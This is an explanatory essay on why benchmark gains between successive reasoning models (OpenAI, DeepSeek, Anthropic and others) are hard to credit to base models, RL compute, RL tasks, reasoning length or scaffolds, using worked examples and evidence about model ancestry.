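# Why gains between generations of reasoning models are hard to attribute

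## What changes from one reasoning model to the next, and what it means to credit one change

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek replace their reasoning models every few months and announce each replacement with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. The new scores are usually higher than the old ones, but the reason is hard to establish because a developer may change the underlying network, the training that teaches it to reason, the length of the reasoning, and the tools and software used in the test between two releases.

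A generation is a released reasoning model that succeeds an earlier one from the same developer. OpenAI's o3, for example, is the generation after o1. Crediting part of the gain between two generations to one change requires knowing what score the other changes would have produced without it. This section covers the changes that could deserve credit in the order in which a developer builds and tests a model.

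### Building the model

Development starts with pretraining, in which a network learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is the base model, which has not yet been trained to reason or to follow instructions. A base model will probably continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but it may well follow a bare exam question with another exam question, because exam papers in its data list questions one after another.

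Many developers then add mid-training, which is further training between pretraining and post-training, often on newer or reasoning-heavy data such as maths problems and computer code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. It reports about 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining for the larger model and 100 billion tokens for each mid-training run. The team deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the mid-training data to prepare the network for the later stages.

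*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "mid-training" has no standard definition, and adopts a broad one that covers any intermediate phase on more specialised data, typically longer than fine-tuning and shorter than pretraining. Without a standard definition, two developers can both publish scores for a "base model" but measure it at different points in training. For example, the network that Ettinger and colleagues released under the name "Base" had already gone through mid-training, so it had seen examples of reasoning.

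Post-training is all training after the base model is finished. It usually begins with fine-tuning on examples, in which the network learns to imitate good answers, such as a worked solution to an algebra problem. The Olmo team added a round of preference tuning, which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Suppose the model writes sixteen solutions to an algebra problem and a checking program finds that five end in the right number. Training then makes solutions like those five more likely. The research group Epoch AI noted in a 2025 essay that when DeepSeek trained its R1 model, it rewarded only the final answer, not the steps leading to it. Long chains of reasoning still appeared, because they led to right answers more often.

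RL tasks are the problems that the model attempts during this stage, such as competition maths or faults in real software. RL compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the developer uses for the stage, including those for generating the attempts. If the model writes one million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, RL compute includes the operations for generating ten billion tokens as well as those for adjusting the network.

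A developer can save a model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, at any point in training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. After the first Olmo 3 release, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Checkpoints from before and after those 21 days share a base model and differ only in RL. Some open projects publish a checkpoint for each stage of training. For example, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a 16-billion-parameter model with released weights from pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL.

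### Testing the model

Finished weights do not yet have a score. Someone has to run them on a benchmark, and that person makes further choices.

Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text a model writes while working towards its answer. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 might write the reasoning tokens "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68" before answering 408. Developers often hide these tokens. OpenAI keeps the text from the user but reports the number of tokens and charges for them as output. According to its guide for programmers, a response usually uses anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

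Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model reasons. A tester might send the same problem to the same model at "low" and at "high" and get 500 reasoning tokens the first time and 20,000 the second. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", but not every model accepts every value. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rejects "none". In the evaluations of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the same model's accuracy and output length both rose steadily with the effort level, on reasoning problems and on tasks with tools.

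The default effort level, and the amount of thinking a given level produces, can also change between generations. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes the setting as a behavioural signal rather than a strict token budget, and says that the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5. The default is high on Claude Opus 5 but medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so a tester who uses the default for both compares them at different effort levels.

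Tools are programs the model can call during a test, such as a web search or a code interpreter. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated turns. For a software benchmark, a simple scaffold might give the model a bug report, run the commands it writes, return the error messages, and repeat until the model reports the bug fixed or the budget runs out. A better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model, for example by returning clearer error messages.

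All of these can change in a single step. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one such step in unusual detail. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with 671 billion for its predecessor, V3.2, and a different internal design. DeepSeek pretrained it on refined data and added examples of tool use during mid-training. In post-training, DeepSeek replaced the previous generation's mixed RL stage by training specialist models with RL in separate fields, then training one final model to match the outputs of more than ten of them. The V4 models also have a new format for calling tools, and in tasks with tools they keep their earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message, whereas V3.2 discarded it.

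A confound is something that changed together with the cause under study and could also explain the result. If a school changes its maths textbook and its maths teacher in the same term, the teacher is a confound when judging the textbook. In the step to V4, the base model and the post-training both changed, so each is a confound for the other. More data from the same kind of comparison does not help. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether post-training makes models invent references, faces the same difficulty with closed commercial models. They come without a base-model version, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of post-training from other differences between the models. The study's main tests therefore use open checkpoints, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the successive stages of Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from that Llama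 model.

### A score as a function of its inputs

A little notation makes the idea of credit exact. Let

score = S(b, c, d, n, u, h)

where b is the base model, c the RL compute, d the RL tasks, n the number of reasoning tokens, u the tools and h the scaffold. S is the average over many runs, since the same model can pass a problem once and fail it the next time. Mid-training and fine-tuning are inputs too. The formula leaves them out to stay short, and a careful comparison has to hold them fixed as well.

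Attribution is a statement of how much of a gain would have been absent had one change not been made. In the notation, it is the difference between two values of S with one input changed. Writing 0 for the old generation and 1 for the new one, the credit due to the base model is

S(b₁, c, d, n, u, h) − S(b₀, c, d, n, u, h)

with the other five inputs the same in both terms. The definition leaves one choice open: those five can all stand at their old values or all at their new ones. The worked example below shows when the choice matters.

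A launch announcement gives the value of S with all the old inputs and with all the new ones. If all six inputs changed, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations of old and new, and the public sees the results for only two. Attributing the gain to any one change requires the result for at least one of the other 62. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a pass rate of 74.2% on Deep-SWE v1.1, a software benchmark, against 54.4% for the preceding model. A better base model, more RL on software tasks or longer reasoning could each produce this 19.8-point difference, and the two pass rates fit each explanation equally well.

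Some analysts instead express a gain as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times its original pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the newer model's score. This figure measures the size of an improvement but doesn't identify its cause. If the older model would have needed ten times its pretraining compute, the compute-equivalent gain is 10, even if the developer left pretraining unchanged and improved only the RL.

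### One pair of scores, three possible histories

In an invented case, a developer changes only two things between an old model and a new one: the base model and the RL, including both its compute and its tasks. The old model scores 40 and the new one scores 70, with the same reasoning length, tools and scaffold in both tests. Testing two mixed models, one with the new base and the old RL and the other with the old base and the new RL, would show what each change did. The developer may have built them internally but has published neither. The table gives three possible pairs of scores for the mixed models.

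| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base, old RL (published) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| New base, old RL (unpublished) | 65 | 45 | 45 |
| Old base, new RL (unpublished) | 45 | 65 | 45 |
| New base, new RL (published) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Points from the new base alone | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Points from the new RL alone | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Points from the combination | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Outsiders see scores of 40 and 70 in both worlds. In world A, the new base alone raises the old model's score from 40 to 65, and the new RL alone raises it from 40 to 45, so the gains of 25 and 5 points add up to the full 30. In world B, the base contributes 5 points and the RL 25. A developer should therefore look to pretraining for its next improvement in world A and to RL in world B.

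World C is of another kind. Each change alone adds 5 points, and 20 of the 30 points appear only when both are present. The general formula for this combined part, which statisticians call an interaction, is

S(new, new) − S(new, old) − S(old, new) + S(old, old)

and here it comes to 70 − 45 − 45 + 40 = 20. The choice that the definition left open now makes a difference. Starting from the old model, the new base earns 5 points. Starting from the new model and taking the new base away, the score falls from 70 to 45, so the base earns 25. The same two figures hold for the RL. It is therefore true in world C that 25 of the 30 points depended on the new base, and equally true that 25 of the 30 depended on the new RL. Someone who adds the two claims together arrives at 50 points of explanation for 30 points of gain.

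An analyst can impose a split by averaging each change's contribution over the two possible orders of making the changes, a rule known in economics as the Shapley value. This credits the base and the RL with 15 points each. That is a defensible way to divide the credit, but 15 points is neither the gain from adding one change to the old model (5 points) nor the loss from removing one from the new model (25 points).

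One more published score, for the new base with the old RL, would narrow the possibilities. If it were 65, only world A would fit. If it were 45, worlds B and C would both remain, and telling them apart would require the score of the old base with the new RL.

World C might look like a contrived case, but controlled experiments have produced versions of it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the matter in chess, where they could afford to vary both stages. They pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning made up of possible continuations of a position, and ran RL on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL they fitted the law

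R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here R is the share of puzzles that the model solves at a single attempt, C is the RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the network predicts moves in games it has not seen. N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The first term is the score at C_ref. The factor g is the number of points added by each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it grows mainly with T. Better pretraining therefore raises both the starting score and the gain from further RL.

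The interaction follows from the law by subtraction. If the old base has slope g₀ and the new one g₁, and RL compute rises from C₀ to C₁, the part that belongs to the combination is

(g₁ − g₀) × (log₁₀ C₁ − log₁₀ C₀)

With invented slopes of 4 and 6 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, and a hundredfold increase in that compute, the interaction is (6 − 4) × 2 = 4 points. It is zero only if the slopes are equal or RL compute did not change. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern across 14 checkpoints, with different amounts of pretraining, of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. They treat the law as a local trend. It breaks down near the top of the scale, where the strongest models approached full marks on easy puzzles and their slopes flattened. Close to such a ceiling the interaction can turn negative, because when two changes each solve the same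 remaining problems, the points for those problems are gained only once.

The effect of the RL tasks also depends on the base model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models of 100 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic stories, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems of two to ten operations. RL on problems within that range made the models more reliable but did not widen the set of problems they could solve at least once in 128 tries. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the range, widened that set. The base model and the number of RL samples were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of tasks.

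A further experiment in the same work comes close to a pure world C. Zhang and colleagues kept the RL recipe fixed and varied how often a certain type of story appeared in pretraining. When those stories made up none or 0.1% of the data, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to them. At 1%, it succeeded, even on the longest problems. That gain can't meaningfully be credited to either the 1% or the RL alone. These are very small models on artificial tasks, so the sizes of the effects can't be assumed to hold for commercial systems. But the results show that an additive split, as in worlds A and B, is an assumption that needs evidence.

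The distinction between "base" and "RL" can also become less clear over time. Epoch AI observed that a reasoning model's correct solutions make good training data for later models, including ones that get no reasoning training of their own. It cited the strong maths scores of the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 3 as a sign that this had happened. A new base model may therefore be better partly because of the RL its developer ran on the previous generation. The formula would count those points under b, which is correct by its definition, even though they came from earlier RL.

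### Three questions that sound alike

Discussions of progress often ask "how much came from RL?" and accept answers to three different questions.

**What does more RL do on a fixed base?** This is the difference between S(b₀, c₁, …) and S(b₀, c₀, …). The direct way to measure it is to continue an RL run and test the checkpoints, as the Olmo 3.1 run allows. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits two curves to such runs, an S-shaped law in which the score levels off at a ceiling and a simpler law in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the observed runs closely. Predictions beyond the data held up well to about twice the compute in maths and less well in coding and planning. The gain measured on one base model may differ on another. In the invented example, more RL adds 5 points on the old base in worlds A and C, but 25 on the new base in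 world C.

**What does the new model gain at equal reasoning length?** This comparison fixes only n, so it can't separate the effect of the new base from that of the new RL. Suppose now that the two tests in the example did differ in length, with the old model scoring 40 at 5,000 reasoning tokens per problem and the new one scoring 70 at 20,000. If the new model scores 55 when stopped at 5,000 tokens, the gain at equal length is 15 points, and the other 15 came with the longer reasoning. If the old model scored 44 at 20,000 tokens, the gain at that length would be 26 points. Because the gain depends on the length chosen, a curve of scores against tokens is more useful than a single pair of scores.

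Holding n fixed is also not simple, because training affects reasoning length. DeepSeek gave each reasoning mode of its V4 models a different length penalty during RL, so the usual length of an answer depends on training. More RL can raise a score by making each token more useful, and also by teaching the model to reason productively for longer. A comparison at equal length captures only the first effect. Anthropic states that lower effort also leads Claude to make fewer and shorter tool calls, so a tester who lowers the effort to match token counts changes u as well as n.

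**What share of the whole gain did one cause earn?** Headlines are usually about this question, and it is the most demanding to answer. An answer requires the mixed models and, if there is an interaction, a stated rule for dividing the shared points. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord split the gain from an ordinary model to a reasoning model into a part at equal token count and a part from longer reasoning. He did not do the same for successive reasoning models. He pointed out that the scores of publicly released models would include every improvement unrelated to RL, making the effect of RL look larger than it was.

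The three questions can have very different answers for the same pair of models. In world C, with the lengths just described, adding more RL to the old base gains 5 points, the new model gains 15 points at 5,000 tokens, and the averaging rule assigns RL half of the total. Someone can argue that RL matters little by quoting the 5-point gain, or that it matters a lot by removing the new RL from the new model and quoting the 25-point loss.

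### Who pays, and how often

These answers matter in practice largely because of cost. A developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over all its users, but it pays for longer reasoning with every answer. If an extra $50 million of training serves five billion answers, it adds one cent to each, and twice as many answers would halve that. If the improvement instead comes from writing ten times as many tokens, each answer costs about ten times as much to generate, however many customers there are. Ord concludes that growth through longer reasoning would change the business of AI companies, the risks of the technology and the policies that suit it. Epoch AI was less convinced that the balance between spending on training and spending on use would shift. It expected the two to remain roughly comparable, as they had after earlier techniques that let developers trade one for the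 other, though it called this a guess based on limited data.

Attribution also matters when developers divide a budget between pretraining and RL, because a company that credited its last gain to the wrong stage would put its next budget increase into that stage. In the chess experiments, the best share of total compute for RL in a 20-million-parameter network rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. Starting RL on a weakly pretrained network wasted compute, and so did continuing to pretrain past a certain point.

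## Whether two generations share a base model

If a developer builds two reasoning models on the same base, the base cannot explain a difference between their scores. In the previous section's notation, b₀ = b₁, so the base's credit and every interaction involving it are zero, and the 64 combinations of old and new inputs fall to 32. If the bases differ, two published scores don't show how much of the gain came from the base, as in worlds A and B. Whether the models share a base is therefore the first thing to establish, and a developer could disclose it in one sentence.

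Developers of closed models rarely say which base model they trained from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September 2026. Its section on data and training mentions diverse, filtered datasets and explains how RL teaches a model to reason, but it doesn't name a base model. Outsiders have to infer ancestry from indirect clues, and OpenAI's models are the main example.

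### From GPT-4o to GPT-6

Kourabi and Patel (2026) state in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the base of GPT-4o, a chat model from May 2024, and that post-training and growing RL compute alone drove 18 months of gains. They don't name a source where they make the claim. If they are right, OpenAI ran something close to the experiment that attribution needs, in which the base model stays fixed.

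Epoch AI called GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1, but described the pairing of GPT-4o with o3 as the most speculative in its analysis. It thought it "very possible" that o3 was based on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released two days before o3, in April 2025. If so, using a comparison of o3 with GPT-4o to measure the effect of reasoning training would also count the improvements OpenAI had already made between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

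OpenAI came closest to an answer in a February 2025 paper on competitive programming. The paper attributes o3's improvement over o1, and over a version of o1 specialised for a programming olympiad, to "further RL training". It also says that the test contests, from late 2023 and 2024, took place after the cut-off of o3's training data. A 2023 cut-off is consistent with GPT-4o as the base. "Further RL training" could mean that OpenAI continued o1's run or started a new one on the same base, but it doesn't rule out a new base that also received more RL. OpenAI published the paper two months before it released o3, so the public model may also differ from the one in the paper.

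The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Tests of what the models know about each month, described below, suggest that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share one pretraining run, and that OpenAI later added newer text through mid-training. If so, o3 could be built on GPT-4.1 and still share GPT-4o's pretraining run. But it would no longer follow that post-training and RL "alone" drove the gains, because mid-training would have changed too.

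It is less clear whether GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, shares a base model with earlier generations. Kourabi and Patel, writing a month later, made no exception for it. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, described the GPT-5.2 series as "built on new architecture". If "architecture" meant the internal design of the network, OpenAI could hardly have kept the old weights unchanged, but Microsoft may have used the word more loosely in its marketing.

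OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed GPT-5.5 under its codename, Spud, three weeks before its release in April 2026. Thompson (2026), in *GPT-6*, a running log of news about OpenAI's models, quotes him as saying, "I think of Spud as a new base, as a new pre-train". Brockman added that about two years of research had gone into it. He probably meant that the base model was new, though some readers found "I think of" oddly tentative and wondered whether OpenAI had only refreshed an older network. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* also describes the model as the company's first completely new base since GPT-4.5. That description implies that GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 did not have fully retrained bases, which remains in dispute.

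OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), is less direct. It describes a model "co-designed for, trained with, and served on" two recent types of Nvidia system, but "trained with" could refer to pretraining, RL or both.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed in July 2026, may have kept GPT-5.5's new base model. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Brockman said that GPT-5.5 was "a beginning point" for a series of models. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 now widely available* repeats an unsourced report that GPT-5.6 would be the last model with "this architecture and pre-training", which suggests that at least one earlier model shared them.

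GPT-6 Astra has its own pretraining run. At the launch briefing, OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark described it as the company's largest training run. Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the run used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. According to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Clark also said that Astra improved on Sol by more than Sol had improved on earlier models, as measured by the tests OpenAI monitors during pretraining.

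Clark's remark about a jump to Sol on pretraining tests implies either that Sol had a new pretraining run or that Clark was using "Sol" for the whole family that began with GPT-5.5. The remark also shows that OpenAI has comparable scores for its networks from before the reinforcement learning stage. Those scores would help considerably in separating the base model's contribution from other sources of improvement, but OpenAI disclosed only which jump was larger. The base model certainly changed between Sol and Astra, but so did other things. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

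### Clues in dates, prices and speed

OpenAI publishes several facts about each model that outsiders use as clues. The table gives them for five successive releases.

| Model | Released | Stated knowledge cut-off | Price per million tokens, input / output | Longest input and output together (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 30 September 2024 | $1.25 / $10 | 400,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 31 August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | 400,000 |
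| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 31 August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | 400,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 31 August 2025 | $2.50 / $15 | 1,050,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1 December 2025 | $5 / $30 | 1,050,000 |

A model's knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data end, does not establish whether the model has a new base. Some analysts take GPT-5.2's cut-off as a sign of a new base because it is eleven months later than GPT-5.1's, although the releases were one month apart. But a developer can also move the date forward by mid-training an existing base on recent text, and a new pretraining run on an old collection of text would keep the old date.

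Outsiders have also used a sibling model's cut-off date to infer a model's base. *What is o3's base model?*, an online discussion from before o3's release, notes that the smaller o3-mini had the same cut-off as GPT-4o and o1, and infers that the full o3 used GPT-4o. Commenters objected that OpenAI might have built the small models on a separate base, or trained o3-mini by distillation (teaching one model to imitate another's outputs) into an older small network. One commenter said a later cut-off for the full o3 would be convincing evidence against GPT-4o, though mid-training weakens that test as well.

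Price reflects what a model costs to run, which depends partly on its size. The price doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which is consistent with a larger network. The smaller rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 might also reflect a larger network, but GPT-5.4 accepts much longer inputs too, and those are expensive to process. OpenAI can also change a model's price without changing its weights, as it did when it cut the price of o3 in June 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol costs the same as GPT-5.5, which is equally consistent with a shared base model and with a commercial decision to hold the price.

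Price was informative in the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but speed was misleading. OpenAI noted that larger models are often slower, yet GPT-5.5 takes the same time per token as GPT-5.4. The company attributed this to a redesign of the whole serving system. One change alone, a better way to divide the work on requests among a chip's cores, made token generation more than 20% faster. An outsider judging by speed would have concluded that the two models were about the same size.

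Cost arguments about how often a developer should replace its base model don't settle the matter either, because outsiders can't see all the costs. Suppose a company spends $250 million a month running its main model, and a new base would make the successor 40% cheaper to run. The company would save $100 million a month, so a new base that cost less than that would pay for itself within a month. Those figures favor frequent replacement, but the company would also have to repeat and re-tune its post-training on the new base, and might lose abilities that took many experiments to get right. These additional costs are mostly staff time.

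### Clues in what a model knows and how it reads text

A stated cut-off is a single date, but researchers can get more detail by asking a model about many datable events, such as the deaths of particular people, and plotting the share of correct answers by month. The curve may fall gradually, dip, or rise again where mid-training added newer text. Two models from the same pretraining run should show the same irregularities. *'GPT-5.5' directory*, a list of links on the writer Gwern's website, credits one such plot, of "empirical knowledge cutoffs", to an analyst who goes by bhalstead.

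Readers of that plot noticed that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a dip in late 2023 followed by better knowledge of early 2024, as one would expect if OpenAI had added a block of newer text to an older network. GPT-5.2 lacks that dip and has a much deeper one from mid-2024 to mid-2025, so it looks like a different network. The GPT-5.5 curve suggests that most of its data stops around the end of 2024, almost a year before the stated cut-off.

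This is probably the best evidence available on the closed models, and it has several weaknesses:

- The web contains less text about recent events than it will in a few years, so every curve declines towards the end whatever the training.
- A model may know a fact and decline to give a date, or give one only when it is certain. Post-training shapes that habit. Some readers were surprised that older GPT-4 models appeared to outscore the GPT-5 line, which a difference in willingness to answer could explain.
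- A model may treat the present as an earlier year and answer that a person is alive, even though it has read the obituary.
- Two separate pretraining runs on the same collection of text could produce the same dip, since the gap would be in the data.

The plot also shows differences between models that other evidence groups together. GPT-5.4 has a peak in early 2025 that GPT-5.3 lacks, although both have the same stated cut-off. A new round of mid-training would explain the peak, but so would a new base model.

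The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is a weaker clue. A new tokenizer points to a new pretraining run, because the network learns its whole vocabulary during pretraining, but a matching one is little evidence of a shared base, since developers often keep a tokenizer for several generations. Glitch tokens can also be compared. These are vocabulary entries that appeared so rarely in training that the model handles them strangely, for instance by failing to repeat them. A 2024 comparison of Meta's Llama models by Yuxi Li and colleagues found that models with the same tokenizer but different training data had different glitch tokens. Matching glitch tokens are therefore better evidence of a shared base than a matching tokenizer, but a mismatch is hard to interpret because further training can repair some of them.

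### Clues in the pattern of gains

Another idea is to look at which scores improved. The argument is that better pretraining should raise scores on almost all benchmarks, while extra RL should help mainly on tasks like those in the RL stage. If a new generation made large gains on a few benchmarks and none on the others, that would then suggest an unchanged base model.

OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-6 Astra came from a new pretraining run, so the step to that model can be used as a check. The table compares this step with the one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, using the figures OpenAI published for all four models.

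| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific computing tasks) | 22.4% → 64.6% | 21.4% → 52.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.3% → 57.9% | 44.5% → 55.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% → 96.0% | 92.6% → 93.7% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software tasks) | 72.7% → 74.1% | 69.9% → 67.4% |

Both steps brought large gains on the two Terminal-Bench tests and almost none on the other two. Under the rule, these uneven gains would mean that Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's base, but they would also mean that Astra kept its predecessor's base, which is false. The gains are uneven partly because GPQA Diamond leaves little room for improvement above 94%. Gains spread evenly across the tests would not prove a new base either, because a developer can raise nearly any single score with post-training data aimed at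 it.

### Tests on the weights themselves

When both models' weights are public, a statistical test can replace guesswork about whether they share a base model. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so shuffling them and rearranging their connections to match leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Two networks that began from separate random starting weights would therefore not be expected to match unit by unit. If one descends from the other, however, unit 57 in the first tends to resemble unit 57 in the second, even after much further training.

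The tester computes a number T for how well the units line up, then shuffles one network m times and counts the k shuffles that line up at least as well as the original order. The probability of so good a match between unrelated networks is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + m)

If none of 999 shuffles is as good as the original, p = 1/1000. An owner can defeat this simple version of the test by shuffling the units before release. The tester then first has to find the best way to pair them up. The test also detects only descent through the weights. If a developer trains a new network from scratch on an older model's outputs, the new network inherits behaviour but starts from its own random weights, so the test correctly reports no match.

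Methods that need a model's weights can't be used on GPT-5 or Claude, whose weights are secret. One proposed substitute uses subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher, such as a preference, by training on text that has nothing to do with the trait. Early experiments by Cloud and colleagues found the effect between copies of the same model but not between models initialized independently, which suggested that transfer between two models could be a sign of common ancestry. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) largely undermines this test. It varied the starting weights, the order and source of the pretraining data, the model size and the architecture, and found that the effect didn't require any of them to match.

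### What "the same base" can mean

Even with full access to the weights, whether two models share a base depends on whether that means common descent or the same checkpoint at the start of RL. The second definition is more useful for attribution. Suppose a developer pretrains a network in 2024, builds one reasoning model on it, then mid-trains the same network on a year of newer text and builds a second. A weight test would show common descent, and an analyst might truthfully say that the two models share a base. But RL started from different checkpoints, and the second may already have been stronger.

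Suppose the developer instead repeats the 2024 pretraining from scratch, with the same design and compute but slightly newer data. The weight test would show no relation between the two bases, but they might be almost identical in ability, in which case the new pretraining would explain very little of any gain. For this reason, some analysts of the GPT-5 models count such a rerun as the same base.

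The phrase "based on GPT-4o" is also ambiguous, because GPT-4o is a finished chat model. A reasoning model could start from the pretrained model underneath it or from the chat model itself. The original post in *What is o3's base model?* guesses that o3 started from a third option, GPT-4o fine-tuned on outputs from o1. If so, o1 and o3 share a pretraining run, but o3 already had part of o1's reasoning ability before its own RL began.

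DeepSeek's models are a documented case of this. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek built an early version of R1 on V2.5, partly distilled V3 from it, and then built the released R1 on V3. Comparing the released R1 with V3 therefore understates the gain from reasoning training. Suppose, for illustration, that V3 would have scored 30 without the early R1's text but scored 45 with it, and that the released R1 reached 75 after RL. The comparison would show a gain of only 30 points from RL, because the 15 points that came from the early R1's RL would already be in V3's score.

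Kourabi and Patel report that recycling of this kind is routine. Companies buy or build simulated websites and office programs in which models practise tasks, and they keep the records for later training, including mid-training. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI puts data gathered across separate programmes back into mid-training, which raises performance generally. This is in tension with their claim that the base stayed the same from o1 to GPT-5. If OpenAI kept the same pretraining run but continued to add new data in mid-training, the network that entered RL probably differed each time.

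### What a model name guarantees

A comparison between generations also assumes that each name stands for one set of weights. When OpenAI cut the price of o3, some users suspected that it had quantised the model, storing the weights with less precision to save money. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, replied, "Not quantized. Weights are the same" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that OpenAI would give a changed model a new name in the API, the interface through which programmers use its models, and never changed one there silently. The one exception was chatgpt-4o-latest, a name that explicitly pointed to the current version.

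The promise covers the API. In a footnote to the Astra announcement, OpenAI states that its comparisons use the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the API and in two of its products for work and coding, and that the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is slightly different. A tester who types questions into ChatGPT may therefore measure a different version under the same name.

Published scores for older models can change as well. OpenAI warns in the Astra system card that its comparison values for earlier models may reflect later versions and may differ from the values at launch. When Sol was released in July 2026, Techzine reported its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, as 73.5%. The Astra announcement two months later listed it as 78.5%. A later version, a higher effort setting or a change in the test could explain the five-point difference.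 Astra's perfect score is a gain of 26.5 points over the first figure and 21.5 over the second.

Version numbers are weaker evidence of a shared base than exact model names. OpenAI may have replaced the base between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the shared number in Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, or across Google's Gemini 4 models, is no evidence of a shared base. Analysts have sometimes had to rely on a developer's wording. Epoch AI, for example, treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training because Anthropic had called it an "upgraded version". Assuming a constant base would be especially risky for Google's models if Kourabi and Patel are right that Anthropic, xAI and above all Google gained significantly from larger pretraining while OpenAI's pretraining did not grow.

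## How much reinforcement learning each generation received, and on what tasks

Two reasoning models with the same base can still differ in their reinforcement learning (RL) compute and RL tasks, labelled c and d in the first section. Outsiders rarely see either. Epoch AI found public information on RL compute sparse in 2025, although reasoning models were by then widespread in the industry. Among closed models, the step from o1 to o3 is the best documented, yet the evidence on its RL compute is mainly one chart and one sentence.

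### The tenfold step from o1 to o3

In its livestream announcing o3, OpenAI showed a chart of scores on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, against training compute. On the chart, the final o3 has ten times the compute of o1, but the presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured.

Epoch AI argued that the chart's compute axis almost certainly measured RL compute and left out pretraining. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has about 10,000 times less compute than o3 but still scores around 25% on AIME. If the axis included pretraining, and o3's total was 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest training runs at the time, the early o1 would have had 10²² FLOP for all its training. That is about a three-hundredth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, and a network with so little training would probably solve almost no AIME problems. OpenAI would also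 have had to train several versions of o1 on barely begun pretraining runs, which makes little sense. If the axis shows RL compute, the early points are checkpoints from the start of the RL run.

This is a good argument for leaving pretraining out, but it doesn't show what OpenAI counted, such as whether the figure includes fine-tuning on worked solutions. The chart also gives only a ratio, not the amounts of compute. If o1's RL compute was 1% of its pretraining compute, then o3's was 10% of the same quantity. If o1's was 10%, o3 received as much RL compute as pretraining compute.

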